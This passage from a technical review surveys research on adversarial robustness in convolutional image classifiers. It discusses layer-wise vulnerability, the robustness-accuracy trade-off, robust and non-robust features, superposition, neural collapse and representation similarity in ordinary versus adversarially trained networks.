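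Siddiqui and Breuel also compared a ResNet-50's activations for clean and perturbed images using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the ordinary network, the two groups already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. Such maps can distort distances, but two other mapping methods gave the same result. The perturbed images lay in regions that clean images of any class rarely occupy. This fits the finding that a perturbed image's middle-layer activations don't resemble those of the attacker's chosen class. The perturbation seems to push the image's representation away from those of clean images, and the last layers then assign it to the wrong class.

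### What later layers could undo

Whether a layer counts as vulnerable depends on what is allowed to follow it. A probe allows only a linear classifier, while with retraining the later layers can adapt. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) starts from an earlier framework by Bhagoji and colleagues that allows any function.

That framework takes two images from different classes, say a dog and a cat, and finds the smallest perturbations that give them identical representations at a chosen layer. We can write this as

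d(x₁, x₂) = the smallest ε for which f(x₁ + δ₁) = f(x₂ + δ₂), with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε

At that budget, no classifier using this layer's output can classify both perturbed images correctly. Measuring many such pairs gives an upper limit on the accuracy any later layers could achieve under attack.

However, a layer that never maps different inputs to the same output gets a perfect score, no matter how badly it arranges its features. Its representations of two perturbed images can be identical only if the images themselves are identical, and making an image of a dog identical to one of a cat takes perturbations far larger than 8/255. Early layers of convolutional networks usually output more numbers than they take in, over five times as many in the first layer of ResNet-50. The framework can therefore attribute vulnerability only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, and doesn't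 distinguish good early layers from bad ones.

Mutual information had the same problem, even with no attacker. To address it, Wang and Cullina use a random linear projection to reduce the representation to fewer dimensions before looking for collisions. The attacker then has to match only the projected numbers, which is easier when a layer greatly amplifies small input changes. The measure can therefore distinguish between layers that would all have received a perfect score without the projection.

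This makes the question of which layer causes an ordinary network's errors poorly defined. The early layers may preserve everything a perfect decoder would need to identify the correct class, but amplify the perturbation so much that no later layers that can be trained in practice could identify it.

### Early layers may become less stable during training

Early layers may not start out this sensitive. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much blur, noise and similar corruptions changed networks' representations as ordinary training progressed. It did not test adversarial perturbations, so it is only suggestive here.

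In a ResNet-18, the shallow layers' representations of clean and corrupted images were most alike early in training and grew less alike as training continued. Estimates of the mutual information between the two representations also fell. The deepest layers showed no such trend. Yang and colleagues then froze shallow layers taken from different points in training and retrained the rest of the network. The loss changed more gradually under input perturbations when the frozen layers came from early in training.

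They also used the finding to design a method that stops updating the shallow layers early in training. For a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning the shallow layers to an earlier state partway through training gave 43.1%. However, when they combined early freezing with each of five common augmentation and regularisation methods, accuracy on clean images fell by 2.1 to 2.6 points in four of the five cases.

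One of their checks complicates the idea that robustness "emerges" in early training. They varied the epoch at which the shallow layers stop learning from 0 to 40, and robustness to corruption declined slightly as the layers trained for longer. Layers that stop at epoch 0 keep their random initial weights. If those do as well as briefly trained ones, early training may preserve the stability for a while rather than create it. Siddiqui and Breuel found something similar with adversarial perturbations: when they reset early layers of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 to untrained weights, the network tended to become considerably more robust, although resetting layers usually reduced its accuracy on clean images.

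## Why might a robust network have to discard useful features?

A feature can predict the label well on clean images and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. A network that relies on such features is accurate until someone attacks it, so adversarial training pushes it to rely on them less, and clean accuracy may fall. In the earlier example with u and v, the later layers could have done without v while losing almost no clean accuracy, because v was close to 0 on every clean image. Dropping v could reduce clean accuracy more if v helped predict the label.

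### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which we can calculate this conflict exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

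With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label with probability Φ(0.1), or about 54%. But the average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 1/30. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

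Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.2. Subtracting 0.2y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the accuracy of the average falls to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so its sign doesn't change and still matches y 95% of the time.

The information is still present in the features even though accuracy is only 0.13%. A new probe trained on the perturbed inputs learns negative weights for the weak features and scores 99.87%. The table shows how well each way of reading the features performs as the shift grows.

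| Prediction | Clean inputs | Features shifted by 0.1 against the label | Features shifted by 0.2 against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| Opposite of that sign | 0.13% | 50% | 99.87% |

The retrained probe's high score isn't evidence of robustness either. This perturbation reveals the label, as PGD's can, and the probe would fail on almost every clean input. An attacker could also use half the budget, a shift of 0.1, to reduce the weak features to pure noise, from which no probe of any kind could recover the label.

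### The trade-off theorem

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape the conflict in this problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

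Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 but weak features that look like those of class −1. On clean data, such an input means that the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of examples from that class. Under attack, the same kind of input appears whenever the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which happens in 95% of examples from that class. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so for each percentage point of clean accuracy it gains by following the weak features on these inputs, it loses 19 points of accuracy under attack.

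The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, and more training data wouldn't help. But it makes a strong assumption about the data, that the only feature that survives the attack is wrong 5% of the time. If that feature were always right (p = 1), a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Whether photographs are like this is an open question. People recognise objects without using imperceptible patterns, which suggests that robust features suffice. However, Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

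They also proved that adversarially training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, finds the robust solution to this problem. The trained classifier gives the weak features zero weight and has accuracy p on both clean and perturbed inputs. With ordinary training, accuracy is over 99% on clean inputs and under 1% on perturbed ones. The proof requires slightly stronger weak features than in the example, with η at least 4/√d, which is 0.133 for 900 features.

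A linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, but adversarial training reduced the weight to zero for pixels below a certain correlation. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet's clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.5% with adversarial training at 4/255 and to 79.6% at 8/255. This drop fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because better training methods have narrowed the gap. When there were few training images of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy.

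The theorem limits what a classifier can do but not what a representation can contain, so it doesn't settle whether deep layers discard the weak features. A network could keep all 900 weak features in its penultimate layer and give them zero weight in its final classifier. A new probe trained on clean representations would then score at least 99.87%, even though the network scored 95%. If earlier layers had dropped the weak features, no clean probe could beat 95%.

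### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image datasets really do contain features like the weak ones. They define a feature f as any function from an image to a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

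E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

In the example above, the strong feature's correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.7 at ε = 0.2, so it is robust. A weak feature's correlation goes from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes it useful but non-robust.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 containing only the features that a robust network uses. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's penultimate layer gave nearly the same representation for both. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label, then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's representations. The table gives accuracy on the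 original test images, with perturbation budgets measured in Euclidean length.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Matched to an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matched to a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

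The robust network's penultimate layer therefore preserves enough information about the images to train a new network that correctly classifies 85.4% of clean test images. Most of the drop from 95.3% probably comes from the matching procedure, since the control lost 7.6 points. Training on the matched images also made the new network somewhat robust without adversarial training, though far less so than the robust network.

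Their other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, with a budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a new class, and then labelled the image with that class. To a person, almost every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. For example, a slightly perturbed picture of a dog is labelled "cat". When the new classes were random, a new network trained on this dataset still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

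One objection is that the perturbations might also contain faint robust features of the new class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-class experiment. Leakage is a less convincing explanation for the result of a variant in which every image of a class got the same new label, so that all dogs were labeled as frogs, for example. The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong label, so learning them would lower accuracy on the test images. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, which is good evidence that small perturbations can carry patterns that help to classify clean photographs.

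Some adversarial perturbations work without reversing such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network, do not transfer to others and give a new network nothing useful to learn. A network could learn to resist these perturbations without losing any information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist.

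### Are non-robust features useful without labels?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to question how useful non-robust features are. They reasoned that a useful feature should help with many kinds of learning, including those that use no labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, by the matching procedure. On each version they trained one network with labels and three without. Of those three, one learned to give similar representations to altered copies of an image (contrastive learning), one to fill in hidden patches (masked image modelling), and one to remove noise (a diffusion model).

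They then fitted a linear probe to each network on the same constructed images and measured its accuracy on the original test images. To compare the methods, they divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 when the network was trained with labels and 0.14 with the diffusion model. The corresponding ratios for robust features were 0.88 and 0.86.

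Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. The reverse experiment supports this. A second network trained on non-robust features from a contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it learned contrastively, but 18.7% when it learned with labels.

The low ratios are consistent with non-robust features predicting the class. In the non-robust datasets, the label is related only to a faint pattern, not to the visible object. Nothing in training without labels favors that pattern over the object. The probe results show that the pattern is of little use for learning without labels, which is compatible with the finding that it helps a network trained with them. If adversarial training removes such patterns, it could reduce clean accuracy on the training task but have little effect on the network's usefulness for other purposes.

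The separation between methods is also a matter of degree. Perturbations computed to disrupt the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. A simpler attack, which pushed the representation as far as possible from its clean value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

Li and colleagues also found that robust features alone do not make a network robust. They matched CIFAR-10 images to a network trained with a maximum-norm budget, then trained new networks on those images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy was 3.5% for the network trained with labels and 0.2% for the one trained contrastively. Even when a dataset contains mostly robust features, ordinary training can evidently produce a network that uses them in a fragile way.

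### How training could favour one kind of feature

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, suggest that ordinary training prefers non-robust features, even when robust ones are available, because of how fast a network learns each kind. In their model, an image consists of patches. A class's robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while its non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture.

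Their simulation uses 16 patches, one containing the robust feature at strength 2 and 15 containing the non-robust feature at strength 1. How fast their two-layer network learns a feature early in training depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches. That sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one, so ordinary training learns the non-robust feature first. Once the network classifies the training images well, the loss is so small that the network learns little else.

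Adversarial training begins in the same way, but as the network starts to rely on the non-robust feature, the attack starts to target it. The simulation's attack budget is 1.2, enough to cancel the non-robust feature, which has strength 1, but not the robust feature, which has strength 2. The network stops learning the non-robust feature once it is gone from the perturbed images, while its reliance on the robust feature keeps growing until that feature dominates. Robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

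This account differs from the trade-off theorem in two ways that matter for deep layers. First, the robust feature is enough to classify almost every image, so adversarial training causes essentially no loss of clean accuracy. Second, the network stops strengthening the non-robust feature rather than unlearning it, which might leave enough of it for a probe to find.

The proofs assume a two-layer network, perpendicular features and a one-step attack, so they don't establish what happens in a deep network trained with PGD. But Li and Li saw the predicted pattern on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images. They used the matching procedure to build test images with either robust or non-robust features. As adversarial training progressed, networks got better at classifying the images with robust features, while their accuracy on those with non-robust features stayed lower than under ordinary training.

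### Superposition

A robust network might also represent fewer features because features can interfere with each other. A layer with 20 numbers can hold at most 20 features in perpendicular directions. It can represent more if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works well when most features are absent from most inputs, because few of the overlapping features are then active together.

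An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose a feature's direction has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can raise every feature by 0.1. Raising the target feature directly adds 0.1 to its reading, and raising the other 50 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total change is 0.6, six times what it would be without the overlap.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

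h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The column's length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Dividing the sum of the squared entries of W by 20 therefore gives roughly the number of features represented per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often features were present. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the networks on equal parts clean and perturbed inputs. At any given feature frequency, this training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust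 one.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence for real networks is indirect, because nobody knows the full list of features in a ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features, and found smaller errors on more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that varied in fewer directions could also be easier to reconstruct, so the result is suggestive at best. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and see whether robustness changed with it.

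### Which features does a robust toy network drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy network to study how adversarial training reduces superposition. A network could keep all its features and arrange them with less overlap, or it could represent fewer features. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column in W had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four frequencies tested, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the rest.

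The study also reports that adversarial training reduces "representational power", the sum of the squared entries of W. This sum is 20 times the measure of superposition, so its fall is the same finding on a different scale. It is also a poor indicator of how well the network can perform any task.

In a further experiment, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying them by 6.0, and the other 70 weak by multiplying them by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting. Ordinary networks dropped none when features were present 10% or 12% of the time. The adversarially trained networks removed the weak features from the hidden layer, unlike a classifier that only gives some features zero weight, so a probe of that layer would find almost no information about them.

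The clean result depends heavily on the set-up. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could be several times larger than any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the range of frequencies in which adversarial training made a difference. When features were present more often, both kinds of network dropped most of them, and when features were very rare, both kept them all. And because the network's task was to reconstruct its input, "non-robust" here means small. The experiment shows that adversarial training can make a layer drop features, but it can't show whether image classifiers drop features that predict the class.

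### Does compression make a network robust?

Even if robust networks represent fewer features, compression can make a network less robust, as Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They studied networks in which all but a few neurons, or all but a few directions in a layer's weight matrix, could be removed with little loss. This structure can produce a small number of very sensitive directions in the representation, which an attacker can exploit.

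A layer that responds to fewer kinds of change can still amplify some perturbations more. Suppose a linear layer multiplies changes along each of 100 perpendicular directions by 1, so the squares of its multipliers add up to 100. A more compressible layer could have the same total but multiply changes by 5 along four directions and by 0 along the other 96. A perturbation along one of those four directions would come out five times as large as it would from the first layer.

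Dropping features makes a network more robust only if it drops the ones an attacker can reverse and doesn't amplify the rest to compensate. The adversarially trained toy networks met both conditions, since the total of their squared weights fell along with the number of features. Networks compressed for other reasons may meet neither condition. Barsbey and colleagues derived a bound on robustness that reflects this and confirmed its predictions on synthetic and realistic tasks. Compressible networks were vulnerable to attack whether their compressibility came from regularisation, the architecture or the training process, and the vulnerability persisted under adversarial training.

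## What changes in the deep layers after adversarial training?

Adversarial training could remove fragile features from a network's deep layers, or leave them there but give them little weight. Linear probes could help settle which happens, but there is little direct evidence from them. No published study seems to have trained probes at every layer of matched ordinary, adversarially trained and smoothness-trained networks and tested them on both clean and perturbed images. Researchers have instead used nearest-class-centre accuracy, similarity scores, estimates of mutual information, and the accuracy of hybrid networks built from parts of other networks.

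The results suggest three changes. Adversarially trained networks seem to separate the classes of clean images more gradually with depth. Their deep layers represent the clean and perturbed versions of an image much more similarly. What the networks learn about perturbed training images carries over poorly to new images.

The nearest-class-centre classifier comes closest to a linear probe, because it is itself linear. It picks the class c whose mean representation μ_c is nearest to h. Expanding the squared distance ‖h − μ_c‖² and dropping ‖h‖², which is the same for every class, shows that this is the class with the largest value of

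2 μ_c · h − ‖μ_c‖²

Low nearest-centre accuracy is weak evidence that a linear probe would fail. The nearest-centre rule's weights depend only on the class means, whereas a probe's weights are trained to reduce its errors, so a probe can do much better. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, y + n and n, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. The class centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the nearest-centre rule uses only the sign of the first number and is right 54% of the time. A linear probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover y every time.

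### Neural collapse under attack

Late in ordinary training, once a network classifies all its training images correctly, the representations in its penultimate layer usually develop a simple geometry known as neural collapse. The representations of each class converge on the class centre. The centres become equally distant from their overall mean and spread evenly around it. Measured from that mean, the angle between any two centres has a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes, so with ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. The final classifier then chooses the class whose centre is nearest to the image's representation.

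Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined whether this geometry persists under attacks and adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, using ordinary training, PGD adversarial training and TRADES. The attack used ten steps of PGD against the network's output, with a budget of 8/255.

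In the ordinary networks, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the collapsed geometry of the training images, but adversarial perturbations destroyed it. The perturbed representations moved from their own class centre to near another, even though the attack only raises the loss for the true class and could have left the images between classes. In a second test, the attack pushed every image towards the next class in a fixed order. It always succeeded, and the perturbed images formed new clusters in nearly the same directions as the original centres, though at uneven distances from the middle. A linear probe trained on clean images at this layer would probably make the same mistakes as the network, because the perturbed images lie where clean images of the wrong class would.

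After adversarial training, the clean and perturbed training images both collapsed around their class centres, and the two sets of centres coincided, though the perturbed images were more scattered. A nearest-class-centre classifier on the penultimate layer was therefore robust to perturbations computed against the network, at least on the training images. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

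TRADES produced no collapse on either kind of image, even though both parts of its loss approached zero. By Su and colleagues' measures, the TRADES networks were roughly ten times further from collapse than the adversarially trained ones, so robustness evidently doesn't require collapse. The difference could matter for other uses of the representation, because complete collapse removes every distinction between images of the same class. But the extra variation in the TRADES networks might be noise instead of useful detail, and measuring collapse doesn't show which.

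Two networks can also respond similarly to small image changes and still arrange the classes differently. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, matched ordinary and robust ResNet-18s differed strongly in which image changes affected them, often already in the middle blocks. Networks trained with PGD and with TRADES differed much less from each other.

### Clean class information at each depth

Su and colleagues also measured collapse layer by layer, though only for ordinary and adversarial training. Their main measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between class centres. For example, two classes might have centres at +1 and −1 on a single axis. If each class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of the two variances is 1, and assigning each point to the nearest centre is right 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.25 and accuracy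 is 98%.

On clean images, this ratio fell steadily with depth in both kinds of network, but more slowly after adversarial training, so the middle layers of the adversarially trained networks seem to separate the classes less sharply. This is the best available sign that adversarial training makes the classes of clean images harder for a linear probe to read, layer by layer. However, a probe could compensate for some kinds of within-class spread that the ratio counts in full.

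Class information still builds up with depth in robust networks. In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues measured nearest-class-centre accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images at the convolutional layers of ResNet-18s trained with PGD, TRADES and MART. It rose with depth until it was close to the network's own accuracy, which after 160 epochs was 81.0% for PGD, 81.6% for TRADES and 80.9% for MART. The TRADES result shows that classifying by nearest class centre can be about as accurate as using the final classifier, even without full neural collapse. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without adversarial examples, so we can't tell from it how much robust training reduces accuracy at each depth.

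Estimates of mutual information are also lower in adversarially trained networks. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. At five layers in each, they estimated how much information the layer's output T contains about the input, I(T; X), and about the label, I(T; Y). With adversarial training, both estimates rose later in training and finished lower than with standard training, whether the inputs were clean or perturbed.

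These numbers are poor evidence that information was lost. When activations vary continuously and the network adds no noise, the true value of I(T; X) is infinite. To get a finite estimate, researchers have to add noise to the activations or sort them into bins. The estimate then depends on how far apart the representations are compared with the noise or the bin width. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five representations. If each falls in a separate bin, the estimate is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If three share one bin and two share another, it is 0.97 bits, even though narrower bins could distinguish all five.

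Multiplying every activation by 0.1 could therefore lower the estimate, even though a probe with no penalty on its weights would perform just as well. The estimates also sometimes violated the data processing inequality, which true mutual information always obeys. As the paper explains, they are better understood as measures of clustering. For a given overall spread, tighter classes give a higher estimate of I(T; Y), so the lower estimates in robust networks may reflect the same gradual separation of classes that Su and colleagues found.

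Another experiment in the paper compares estimates within a single network, which reduces the effect of differences in scale between networks. Cutting images into patches and shuffling them, which mainly destroys shapes, lowered the last layer's estimates in adversarially trained networks. Pushing every pixel value towards its minimum or maximum, which mainly removes texture, lowered them only slightly. The results for ordinary networks were more complicated, but texture seemed to have a greater effect. The deep layers of adversarially trained networks may therefore hold more information about shape and less about texture, although shuffling small patches damages texture too.

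### Unused information in robust layers

A robust network's layers may also contain more class information than its clean accuracy suggests. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) investigated this in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* using model stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only a connecting layer, which applies the same affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) at every position in the image grid. Their main experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and tested a join after each of the eight blocks.

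As a check, they split each of the two robust networks they tested into two parts and rejoined them with a connecting layer trained on clean images. In both networks, clean accuracy rose above the original's at almost every join, even though the parts already fit together without the new layer. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell considerably. Since the early part was frozen, the information behind the improvement must already have been in its output.

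This is the closest result to a linear probe of the penultimate layer. In a standard ResNet-18, only averaging over positions and the final linear classifier follow the last block, so training an affine layer after that block amounts to fitting a new linear probe. At earlier joins, the frozen later layers are non-linear, so the gain shows that the information was available to those layers but doesn't show that a linear probe could extract it.

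Robust networks therefore lose some of their clean accuracy because of how they use their representations. The fall in robust accuracy suggests that the extra information is fragile, much like the weak features in the trade-off theorem, which a network could keep in a layer without using. But the experiment doesn't show that robust layers contain as much information as ordinary ones. When Balogh and Jelasity joined the early layers of a robust network to the later layers of an ordinary one, the combined network's clean accuracy was between those of the two original networks.

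### Clean and perturbed representations

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, run the same images through two layers, or run clean and perturbed versions through one layer. Put the two sets of representations in the rows of matrices X and Y, and subtract the mean of each column. Then

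CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images have the same arrangement in both sets, ignoring rotation, reflection and overall scale. It is 0 if the two sets are uncorrelated.

The networks were WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and ResNet-50 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255. In ordinary networks, perturbations barely changed the early layers (up to the first third of ResNet-50), but by the final layer the similarity between clean and perturbed representations had fallen almost to zero. In robust networks, this similarity stayed high until about the last ten layers, counting every convolution, normalisation and activation as a layer. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* finds the same difference between ordinary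 and robust networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. It also reports that making clean and perturbed representations more alike, especially near the end of the network, improves robustness.

High CKA doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on clean images will work on perturbed ones. Suppose a layer outputs two uncorrelated numbers, an irrelevant one with a standard deviation of 10 and the label (+1 or −1). If an attack sets the second number to zero for every image, a linear probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99995. If the attack instead reverses the second number's sign, a probe trained on clean images gets every perturbed image wrong, but CKA stays at exactly 1 because reversing a sign is a reflection, and reflections don't change CKA.

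The results on neural collapse help rule out such cases. A reversal would have moved each class's perturbed images to a different centre, but the clean and perturbed centres coincided in Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. Together, the two studies are good evidence that adversarial training stabilises the deep layers, at least for training images and attacks on the network's output.

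Cianfarani and colleagues also compared the layers within each network on clean images. In ordinary networks, layers formed blocks, with high similarity inside a block and low similarity outside it. In robust networks these blocks faded, and even distant layers had similar representations. The effect grew with the training budget, and using a much wider network hardly changed it. They suggest that robust training is a harder task that leaves the network with less spare capacity, so its layers are less specialised. Because the layers are more alike, probe accuracy might rise less steeply with depth. However, the similarity measure, CKA, can miss small but important directions, and Jin and colleagues still found a clear rise in nearest-centre accuracy across the layers of robust networks.

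### Accuracy on perturbed images before the last layer

A more stable network can still score lower at some layers. In Su and colleagues' ordinary networks, nearest-class-centre classifiers on early layers correctly classified about 40% of perturbed images, more than those on layers of the adversarially trained network. This fits the earlier linear-probe results in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, where attacks on an ordinary network's output left most layers largely unaffected.

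Su and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they attacked each network's own output, so the perturbations differ. In an ordinary network, later layers strongly amplify perturbations, so an attack can succeed while changing little of the class information in early layers. A robust network amplifies perturbations less, so a successful attack probably has to change more of the features that indicate the class.

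Sun and colleagues also compare ordinary and robust networks. Their method for reading an ordinary ResNet-18's middle layers classified 46.1% of attacked images correctly, while the network's own output managed 4.9%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 50.74%, but its accuracy on clean images was 78.48%, compared with 92.24% for the ordinary network. The attack on the robust network targeted the output that produced its score, whereas the attack on the ordinary network did not target the middle layers, so the similar scores of 46.1% and 50.74% do not show that those layers are almost as robust as an adversarially trained network.

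Stitching gives a better idea of what the last layers contribute. When Balogh and Jelasity trained the connecting layer on perturbed images, the last few layers of an ordinary network could replace those of a robust one without losing its robustness. Joining a robust front to an ordinary end at an earlier layer did not work. A network with an ordinary front and a robust end kept some robustness only if the join was within the first few layers. If the join was at the middle or later, and the connecting layer was trained only on perturbed images, the stitched network assigned most inputs to a single class. Adding clean images restored clean accuracy but not robustness.

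Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the last layers are interchangeable because the representations already form clusters by class before reaching them. Even the last layers of a network trained on photographs of house numbers could replace the original ones, provided that the connecting layer was trained on the original network's task. The stability of the deep layers therefore depends mostly on what earlier layers pass to them, as the retraining experiments also suggested. Retraining a robust network's last block on clean images did weaken the network, but training a block allows much more freedom to amplify perturbations than training a single affine layer.

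### Attacks that use intermediate layers

Most adversarial training searches for perturbations that raise the loss at the network's output. The LAFEAT attack builds its loss from the features of intermediate layers as well as the output. Jin and colleagues compared it with attacks that use only the output loss, running each for 100 steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with three robust methods.

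| Network and training method | Clean images | PGD on the output | AutoAttack on the output | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 81.3% | 38.8% | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.5% | 44.9% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 81.1% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 40.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 83.5% | 44.7% | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 84.3% | 49.9% | 47.6% | 45.3% |
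| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 85.2% | 52.0% | 49.3% | 45.9% |

LAFEAT lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The difference is modest, but it shows that even a robust network's output is vulnerable to attacks that its training didn't cover.

The networks made more mistakes under LAFEAT than under PGD, even though LAFEAT reduced nearest-class-centre accuracy less in every block and moved the representations in the last convolutional layer a smaller distance on average. Under PGD, nearest-centre accuracy in the last layers was close to the network's own accuracy, but under LAFEAT the two did not converge.

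Some of the perturbed images that the network got wrong must therefore have stayed closest to the correct class centre. So on perturbed images too, the deep layers contained linearly accessible class information that the final classifier didn't use. This doesn't show that a nearest-centre classifier would be a good defence, because the LAFEAT attack targeted the network's answer, not the nearest-centre classifier's. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a probe on each layer of an ordinary network, but no experiment here did the same with a robust one.

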